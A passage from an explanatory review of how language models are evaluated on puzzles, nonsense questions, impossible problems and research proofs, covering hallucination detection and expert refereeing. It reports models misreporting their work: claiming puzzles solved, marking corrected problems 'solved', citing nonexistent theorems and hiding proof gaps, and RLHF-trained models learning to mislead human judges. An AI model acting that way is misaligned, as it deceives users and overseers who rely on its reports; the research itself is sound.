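The objection about output limits mostly failed. Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit has room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The revised paper drops the sizes above 12. At eight disks, however, the full list needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit, and argues that models choose to stop early. He cites a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. That may explain some failures on very large puzzles,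 but at eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, so those models had made a mistake rather than shortened their answer.

The replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supports this. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They made mostly legal moves but got stuck in loops.

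*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trying to solve the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3 and continued. After move 63, its output incorrectly stated that all the disks were on the last peg.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The programs show that the models could produce the algorithm, but they could easily have recalled it, because the Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses. The program is therefore a worse test than the list of moves for distinguishing the use of a method from recall.

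If the models already knew the algorithm, we would not expect supplying it to help. Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying an algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, where the solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. The models still had to find the solution, so the result does not show that they can't follow a prescribed list of steps.

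A different objection is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently, its chance of getting *m* moves right in a row is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. For *p* = 0.995, the results are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model is equally good at every move. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always took its most probable token. It failed at eight disks, where its accuracy had been 18% with the usual random sampling. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause of the collapse. But a model's most probable token can be wrong, so errors can still accumulate at temperature zero. Repeated runs at that setting should also be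 almost identical, which makes them closer to one observation than to 25.

The better evidence is where the mistakes occur. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same small risk of error, the number of disks should not affect where the first mistake tends to fall. Accumulated error probably accounts for much of the collapse in that puzzle, but not for this pattern.

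The study's data therefore hold up better than the claim they were meant to support. The models of early 2025 did make mistakes in long Hanoi solutions while still well within their output limits. They could not reliably carry out a procedure for hundreds of steps, though they may still have known the procedure. The River Crossing results don't support a general limit on puzzle size.

### Typos, quotation marks and paraphrases

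In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made much smaller changes to existing test sets. They added typos or extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the question, added context such as a persona, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the question. Human annotators and an automated judge checked samples and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for four of the eight main models, averaged over six multiple-choice test sets.

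| | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of its kind, so it is higher than the average loss a user would see. Picking the worst of several noisy results also exaggerates the loss a little.

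These losses are not good evidence of recall, because a typo can make a question harder to read even for a model with a sound method for answering it. Of these changes, paraphrasing should most harm a model that has memorised a question's wording, but it did almost no harm to three of the four models. Those three models may have memorised the facts instead, or GPT-4o's paraphrases may have been easier to read than the originals.

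*Brittlebench* also measures how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the wording. Let *Y* be 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of *Y* over all questions and wordings into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = V<sub>item</sub> + V<sub>prompt</sub>

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute only to the first part, while those it gets right in some wordings and wrong in others contribute to the second. The second part made up about half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat it as an upper limit because they ran each wording only once, so any variation in a model's answers to the same wording also counts as sensitivity to wording.

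A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. When models have similar scores, a difference of a point or two can change their order, so a ranking based on one wording deserves little confidence. Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but reduced the loss from three damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

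GPT-5 might have lost less with more reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models still averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeats and close variants, and occasional independent mistakes could explain much of the shortfall. The best models are therefore much more consistent than GPT-4, whose accuracy swung between nearly 100% and nearly zero. But an average can hide a few questions on which a model still swings that widely, and people who write stumping prompts will look for those questions.

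### Other reasons why a score can change

**Ambiguity.** The Alice question assumes that all the children have the same parents. If some are half-siblings, the brother may have a different number of sisters. In the version about friends, Nezhurina and colleagues removed this ambiguity by stating that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. Questions with irrelevant clauses are harder to defend against the charge of ambiguity, because people expect the details in a question to matter. Someone who reads that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder whether they count. Giving people the same altered questions would show how often the clause misleads them too.

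**Sampling noise.** If a model is right with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, its measured score has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that is right half the time, the standard error is 9 percentage points with 30 attempts and 16 points with ten. GPT-4's swing on the Alice question is far too large to be noise, but the small differences between sizes in the ten-run replication could easily be noise. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 points. Its scores on two sets of questions generated from the same templates will therefore often differ by several points, even if the new names and numbers have no effect.

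**Altered difficulty.** Increasing a puzzle's size by one does not lengthen the shortest solution equally in every puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that the shortest solution grows in proportion to the size *N* in Blocks World, takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves in Checker Jumping, and roughly doubles in length with each added disk in Tower of Hanoi. The paper argues that the number of available moves and how local their effects are also limit what a model can learn. Nezhurina and colleagues criticise *The Illusion of Thinking* for letting difficulty and length change together. Their four versions avoid this by using only small numbers and the same single step. That makes a failure easier to interpret but restricts the test to very simple problems, and they acknowledge that their versions lack variety.

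A model may do well on a changed problem because the changed version was in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed a possible sign of models having trained on test questions in results from the AIME, a math competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but models did worse. The models had had more opportunity to see the 2024 questions.

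Nezhurina and colleagues suspected the same of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, about a month after they published the Alice question. It answered the original versions almost perfectly and also did well when Bob replaced Alice. Its accuracy dropped sharply on a new version, in which they gave the numbers of Alice's sisters and Bob's brothers and asked how many brothers Alice has. A month is little time for the question to enter a model's training data, although similar riddles are much older.

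To see whether training could produce this pattern, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the Alice template. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly 100% on most of the original versions, and it also improved on the version about Bob. It still did badly on the version with both siblings. Changing the names and numbers therefore does little to rule out recall once a template is public, and a fair retest needs an unpublished problem with a different structure.

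## Questions with no valid answer, and how invented answers are detected

A model that solves a familiar puzzle may have worked out the answer or remembered it. If a question has no valid answer, there is no correct answer to remember. For example, Hofstadter asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt. Any date a model gives must be invented, unless the model is repeating GPT-3's answer from the published exchange.

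A direct answer to a nonsense question is almost by definition a confabulation. Wrong answers to ordinary questions are harder to interpret. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia may have learned the mistake from a text, and sometimes the answer key is wrong.

### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that publishes rankings of language models, wrote the nonsense questions in BullshitBench. The first version had 55 general questions. Version 2 has 100. According to Steel.dev, which hosts a copy of the leaderboard, 40 are about software and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics.

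The questions put real technical terms into a form that looks legitimate. Gostev used 13 techniques for this, such as making up a plausible framework, applying a real mechanism where it can't work, and nesting one piece of nonsense inside another. AI Productivity quotes a question about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. This measure of earnings doesn't depend on when customers pay, so it wouldn't change even if a bolder font got an invoice paid sooner, and a dashboard only displays the figures. If a model attributes 60% of the variation to the font, it has made up that figure.

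Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each grade every reply. A reply earns 2 points if it rejects the question as incoherent (clear pushback), 1 if it points out a problem but still goes along with the premise (partial challenge), and 0 if it treats the question as valid (accepted nonsense). The final score is the mean of the three grades.

Arena gives results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including these:

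| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

Arena also says that Claude models hold the top 11 places, with the 11th scoring 74%, which can't be right if Qwen scored 78%. Still, the differences between companies are large and fairly new. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025 every model accepted nonsense at least half the time. The results only cover models up to early 2026.

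More reasoning often didn't help, and several model families did worse with reasoning switched on. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they spend the extra effort constructing an answer. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique based on 8,000 replies, compares reasoning settings for 25 models. More reasoning raised the scores of 8 models, lowered those of 11 and made no clear difference to 6. Most of the average changes were small. On a scale from 0 to 2, OpenAI's models lost 0.09 and Anthropic's gained 0.04, but Moonshot's lost 0.27.

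### Does the test reward bluntness?

The critique's main objection is that the score mixes whether a model notices the nonsense with whether it refuses to go along with it. The grading instructions give 0 to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. Asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring framework around it. All three judges gave the reply 0.

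To estimate how common such replies are, Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 replies graded as accepted nonsense for phrases like "not a real concept" and found them in 194, or 6%. This is probably too low, because the same search found such phrases in only a third of the replies graded as clear pushback, though all of those had presumably noticed the problem. If the search misses the same proportion of cases among the failures, the true share would be about 18%. A broader count in the critique reaches 25%, but it includes words such as "metaphor", which were more common in failures than in clear pushback.

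Bluntness could raise Claude's scores in particular. Its replies averaged about 1,500 characters, against 3,900 for models not known to be related to it, and the judges must decide whether the answer outweighs the pushback. According to the critique, the rubric penalises long replies. However, a model that rejects a question has less to write about, so short replies would tend to score better even if the judges ignored length.

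A recalculation in the critique tests the objection more directly by giving 1 point instead of 0 to replies that explicitly mentioned the problem. Anthropic's average rises from 1.35 to 1.36 and OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78, so the gap stays the same. The gap would barely change if the adjustment were three times as large. The objection is a good reason not to call the score a "detection rate", as the project's charts do, but replies wrongly graded as complete failures don't explain Anthropic's lead. Style could still affect whether a reply counts as clear pushback or only as a partial challenge, which the recalculation doesn't address.

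There is also a good case for the strict grading, which the critique accepts. A lawyer who receives a scoring framework for fiduciary intensity may well believe the concept is real, regardless of what the model detected while producing the framework.

All three judges come from companies whose models are in the ranking. GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more than the other two judges did, which raises their final score by about 0.09. The Claude judge scored Claude models slightly lower than the other two did, so Anthropic's lead doesn't seem to come from its own judge. But if all three judges favored the same style of reply, only a comparison with human graders could reveal it.

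A more basic limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to every question, valid or not, would get full marks.

### Possible and impossible versions of one problem

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair is solvable, and the other changes a single value or assumption so that the situation it describes can't exist. The prompt didn't mention that a problem might be faulty, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

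In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, and in the valid version a gauge shows that movement. In the impossible version, the gauge shows a downward movement of 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the reading and based its whole answer on it. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the beam, ignored it, solved the corrected problem and marked it "solved".

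Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 3. A lead on BullshitBench therefore doesn't mean every Claude model is good at rejecting faulty questions. Most models rarely rejected the valid versions of these problems. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 10 impossible problems and 14 valid ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. A test with only impossible problems would have counted those 10 rejections as successes.

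Problem-solving skill didn't fully explain the results either. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7.

Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem, as Fable did with the beam. An engineer reading the reply would learn of the correction, so these are hardly confabulations, but a program that read only the status would treat the original problem as solved. Yang and Wang used AI raters to classify the replies, and no human checked the classifications. Eight of the 12 cases involved the beam and its gauge, where it is natural to ignore a bad reading.

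The results depended heavily on the choice of status labels. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect. Opus 4.8 went from 9 rejections to 30, but it solved only 19 of the valid problems, down from 24. The retest also showed that such scores can be unstable. With the original labels, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three runs, but it rejected only 12 when retested with the same prompt and model name. BullshitBench's 8,000 replies include only one per question for each configuration, so a similar swing could easily go unnoticed there.

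### Videos that don't show the outcome

A question can make sense and still be unanswerable from the evidence provided. For *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) generated 1,404 pairs of physics questions about simulated videos, with one answerable and one unanswerable question in each pair. Sometimes a wall hides the crucial moment, and sometimes the video of a chaotic scene, such as tumbling dice, ends before anyone could predict the result. In half of the pairs, both questions are about the same video, and the unanswerable one asks, for instance, about a ball of a colour that never appears.

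The test's score requires a model to answer when it can and hold back when it can't:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

A model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest of the 16 models under the standard prompt, answered 63% of the answerable questions correctly. It abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions and 1.5% of the answerable ones, which gives a score of 0.63 × (0.49 − 0.015), or about 0.30. The official score is 0.292 because it is averaged over four parts of the test. GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting was more accurate, at 69%, but abstained on only 9% of the unanswerable questions and scored 0.057.

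Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 confabulated answers from each of six models and found that between 87% and 99% of each model's answers described something the video didn't show. The standard prompt never mentions abstaining, which might excuse a best guess about a hidden collision, but most of these answers also invented evidence for the guess.

When the instructions said to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, models typically abstained almost twice as often on the unanswerable questions, with little change in accuracy. This suggests they had answered such questions partly because the instructions hadn't told them they could abstain. They also detected impossible questions about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. Reasoning had mixed effects, much as on BullshitBench. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more often when it should, but on one set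 of impossible questions the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained 72% of the time, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. The reasoning version sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning and then answered confidently.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who guess when unsure on a hard exam because a blank answer earns nothing. They argue that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors. If nothing in its training text helps a model tell a true statement from a similar false one, it will sometimes produce the false one. For example, a model can easily learn how dates are written, but that doesn't help it work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that a model that predicts text well should sometimes hallucinate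 even under ideal conditions.

That accounts for where the errors come from. To explain why they persist, Kalai and colleagues point to the way most tests are graded. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, the expected score from guessing becomes

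*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, guessing pays if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3 points, it has to be more than 75% likely.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
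| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

On a 100-question test, two models might both be able to answer 60 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 8 of them right and scores 68, so it ranks higher despite making 32 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model would score 68 − 32 = 36 and rank below the first.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and names some of the tests. MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two widely used multiple-choice exams, have no "I don't know" option. WildBench, which grades replies to real users out of ten, gives some credit for uncertainty, but "I don't know" can score lower than a fair answer with minor inventions. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the tests that dominate the leaderboards are scored. They think another hallucination test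 would do little if all the others kept rewarding guessing.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much confabulation comes from grading. It also applies less directly to nonsense questions, because a direct answer to one is never right and a fair grader would give it no credit. Grading probably affects these questions through habit, since always answering is rarely penalized in training if nearly every question there has an answer. Models abstained more often in TRAPSBench when the instructions allowed it, which fits this account but could also reflect a more general tendency to follow instructions.

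A penalty also only helps a model that has some idea of how likely it is to be right.

### Semantic entropy

One way to estimate that from outside is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy, which is calculated in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the random draw switched on.
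2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A second program judges whether one answer follows from another, and two answers belong together if each follows from the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

If a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the answers falls into group *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib's target ten times. Five answers say KRAS G12C, three say KRAS G12D and two name some other protein. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so

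H = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

If all ten answers name KRAS G12C, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The second step makes the entropy "semantic". "It targets KRAS G12C" and "The target is the G12C mutant of KRAS" are different texts with the same meaning. If a model worded the right answer in ten different ways, comparing the texts would give an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as for ten answers with different meanings, while comparing the meanings would give 0.

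The method doesn't need an answer key or retraining. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the method consistently found errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens, and suggests it as a safety check in hospitals. It would probably have caught GPT-3's explanations of the meaningless correlation with Donald Trump's tweets, since one attempt involved corn and another involved krill.

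An invented answer that a model repeats every time scores 0, the same as a fact the model consistently gets right. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to detect such errors, which their narrow definition of confabulation excludes. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* raises the same problem for explanations, which can be statistically confident but invalid.

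A low score can also occur by chance. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten will still produce ten matching answers 35% of the time. A question with many good answers, such as a request for the name of a river, will produce high entropy if the model can correctly name many rivers. When compatible answers are wrongly put in separate groups, as "1998" and "1 October 1998" were, five of each give 0.69 nats even though they don't conflict.

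### Signals inside the model

Other researchers look for signs of invented answers in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the question is answerable.

Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B using one part of TRAPSBench and tested them on another. Given one answerable and one unanswerable case, the best probe ranked them correctly 91% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer. The team concludes that the models detect missing evidence but don't indicate this in their answers.

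A probe can be highly accurate without detecting anything about the model's own knowledge. If most of the unanswerable questions in a test mention 2026, a probe can identify them by the year, as could a program that saw only the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) controls for this in every result. It trains four classifiers on features of the question, such as its words, length and subject, and counts only the accuracy that the hidden state adds to the best of them.

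The study tested three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The questions covered well-known facts, events after the models' training data ended, and obscure older facts, which were included so that a probe couldn't identify known facts by age alone. One question was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

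Kazei used a model's hidden state just before the first word of its answer to predict whether it would refuse or confabulate. These predictions were better than those based on the question alone by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. The gain for Llama 3.2 3B was 2.2 points, which could be noise. All of Qwen's refusals were to questions about recent events, so Kazei also compared refusals and confabulations on those questions alone, and the gain was 9.6 points. But Qwen's hidden state improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by only 2.4 points, which could also be noise.

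The signal in Qwen was quite shallow. Its refusals nearly always began "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe had mostly picked up that the model was about to write "As". Kazei then altered the hidden state to push the model towards refusing. With a strong enough push, all 30 wrong answers tested began like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the first word had much the same effect. A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all the correct answers intact, so it changed how the model began its reply without changing its knowledge.

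Kazei's results are also a reason for caution about TRAPSBench. Pramono and colleagues made a model abstain more or less often by altering its hidden state, and they treat this as evidence that the model represents missing evidence internally. They may be right, but Kazei's results show that such a change can work through the opening words.

Kazei also searched Qwen for a sign of confabulation itself, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into recurring features. Of the 32,768 features, one corresponded to the opening of a refusal, but none marked a made-up answer. Kazei suggests that Qwen confabulates through its normal process of answering when the fact is missing, so there may be no special state to detect. The search used a single set of features that captured about half of the variation in the hidden states, so it could have missed such a sign. Earlier studies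 of Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Kazei cites, found instead that the model refuses by default unless it recognises the name in the question.

The most encouraging result for building a detector came from Llama, whose hidden state improved predictions of whether its answer would be correct by 25 and 21 points on two other sets of trivia questions. Most of that gain remained when Kazei left out the refusals. A Qwen model larger than Llama gained only about 6 points on the set where Llama gained 25, so size doesn't explain the difference. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it used to answer confidently and wrongly, which may have strengthened the signal, but the two model families differ in too many other ways to be sure.

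None of the models in this study had more than about 4 billion parameters. An automated check of 400 of the questions flagged 22 for a wrong answer key or a false premise. Many questions also came from the same templates, so near-copies could appear in both the training and the test data of a probe. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), which looks for internal signs of impossible descriptions such as "square circle", avoids this overlap by testing its classifier only on families of statements absent from its training data.

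## How expert readers judge fluent answers

Semantic entropy and probes can indicate that a model may be making something up, but they don't assess its argument. If the answer is a long proof or explanation, an expert usually has to read it. The hardest thing to catch is filler, which is fluent text in place of a missing step.

### What a reader has to check

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that *n*² − *n* + 41 is prime for every positive whole number *n*. The model works out the first five values (41, 43, 47, 53 and 61) and confirms that each is prime. It shows that the expression is always odd, because *n*² − *n* is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, one of which must be even. Then it writes that the general case follows "by standard arguments about quadratic polynomials" and cites Leonhard Euler, who discussed the expression in 1772.

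Everything before the last sentence is correct but does little to support the claim. Five primes don't prove that the sixth value is prime, and many odd numbers are not prime. The whole claim depends on the "standard arguments", so a reader needs to find that step. It helps to ask what each step would prove on its own.

The reader then has to check that step independently. Trying a few more values would mislead, since the expression gives a prime for every *n* from 1 to 40. It is quicker to look for an *n* that gives the result an obvious factor. At *n* = 41 the last two terms cancel and leave 41², so the claim is false.

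The citation needs a separate check. Euler wrote about this polynomial, but he noted only that its first forty values are prime. A reader who looks him up will find the right polynomial in a real source, and may stop before noticing that Euler's claim is weaker.

All this takes a few minutes with school algebra. In a research proof, each of these checks can take a specialist hours.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

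The most thorough record of experts doing this work comes from First Proof, which tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. The first batch was informal and had no grading scheme. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions in February and kept their answers encrypted until the 13th. Anyone could try the questions with any system and discuss the results online. A question might have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an answer could differ from the author's and still be right, and the organisers thought only a human expert could judge.

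For the second batch, in June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the systems themselves and recruited referees (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. A technical fault left one harness, ProofCouncil, without an answer to one of the ten problems, so the referees had 39 solutions to read.

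Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them reviewed each solution under a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The referees gave most weight to correctness. The editors then used the referees' reports to give each solution one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
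| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy can't clearly be saved | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as a pass, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this total combines four systems, none of which scored 70% on its own. ProofCouncil passed on six problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each passed on five, and a harness from Princeton, whose run had technical trouble, passed on one.

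Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing a gap in the argument. If the referee would trust the fix without reading it, the revision was minor. This is a good test for any fluent argument because it shows whether the gap is a missing detail or a missing idea.

In their reports, referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out the routine parts meticulously and passed over the hardest steps. The systems sometimes attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or to a paper that didn't contain it. One solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, was pleasant to read until its most important step, where the referees found a vague paragraph and references to well-known works unrelated to the claim.

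On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a numbered theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and used it to derive the required result in a few lines. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove. It does not appear in the paper, as all three referees noticed.

### A missing "almost"

A less obvious case shows why expertise matters. Three mathematicians contributed a problem about a quantity that varies along a line segment and changes under random noise, with an abrupt push whenever it is at zero. The task was to prove or disprove that this system has at most one invariant distribution, which is a set of probabilities for its possible states that stays the same over time. The problem had taken them four to five weeks.

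ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its solution as complete. The first part proved that an invariant distribution exists, which is fairly easy, and the referees found it correct. To prove uniqueness, the system relied on a published result about where the process can go from a given starting state. It cited the result as holding for every starting state, but the result holds only for *almost* every one, which allows exceptions that together have probability zero under the distribution in question.

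The exceptions have probability zero under one invariant distribution, but a second could be concentrated entirely on them. A result that doesn't cover those states therefore can't rule out a second invariant distribution.

The important step was easy to find because it was labeled the "key point" in the solution. The citation was hard to check because it concerned the right subject and differed from its source by one word. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. All three referees recommended rejection.

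The conclusion was true, though. ProofCouncil also concluded that there is at most one invariant distribution, and its proof was essentially flawless. The proof took a different route from the human authors' and established a somewhat stronger result along the way. A reader who compared only the conclusions would have given both systems full marks. Expecting the human authors' argument might also have led a reader to distrust the correct proof.

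The UCLA harness took a third approach, listing several conditions that would each imply uniqueness and stating that it hadn't proved any of them. The referees rejected this solution too. They had only four verdicts to choose from, so an admitted gap got the same grade as a hidden one, although a hidden gap takes far longer to find.

### How good writing gets in the way

Readers of human work often treat clear, careful prose as a sign of careful thinking, and the two are probably correlated to some extent in human writing. In the second batch, the quality of the writing often didn't match the quality of the reasoning. The matroid solution was clear but lacked its central argument. The UCLA harness produced a correct proof about lattices that one referee found "quite difficult to check line-by-line". It also produced a correct topology proof that the referees agreed was too badly written to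 publish.

Detail can also mislead. One correct solution explained a step with "because (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1". Pages of such detail look rigorous, but they use up the attention a reader should give to the one step that needs close checking.

According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof with Rachel Ward, said that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers cost about $12 each to produce, but checking one required two or three specialists, whom the organisers had to find, invite and bring together in one place.

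These referees knew that AI systems had written the proofs, and they were looking for mistakes. Readers with less time and knowledge are easier to persuade. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on signals of human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 on programming problems. The trained models sometimes argued from invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators tried.

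Those models were far weaker than current ones and the readers were under time pressure, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to specialists reading a proof in 2026. But the mechanism could easily be more general, because training that rewards answers for winning approval also rewards mistakes that reviewers tend to miss.

References can have a similar effect. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from *Search Arena*, a site where users compare two answers from models that can search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. The voters were ordinary users asking their own questions, so the votes are better evidence about everyday reading than about refereeing. The citations alone may not have caused the preference, because answers with more of them may differ in other ways.

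Referees who open the cited paper have some protection against this. In the second batch, they found citation problems in many solutions, including some from harnesses whose designers had tried to build in citation checks.

### Charging for wrong proofs

In the third batch, in October 2026, reviewers scored correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could cost a system points. A problem that a system declined counted as zero, and a solution counted as correct if its scores averaged at least 0.5, according to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. The totals can therefore include proofs with small, easily corrected errors.

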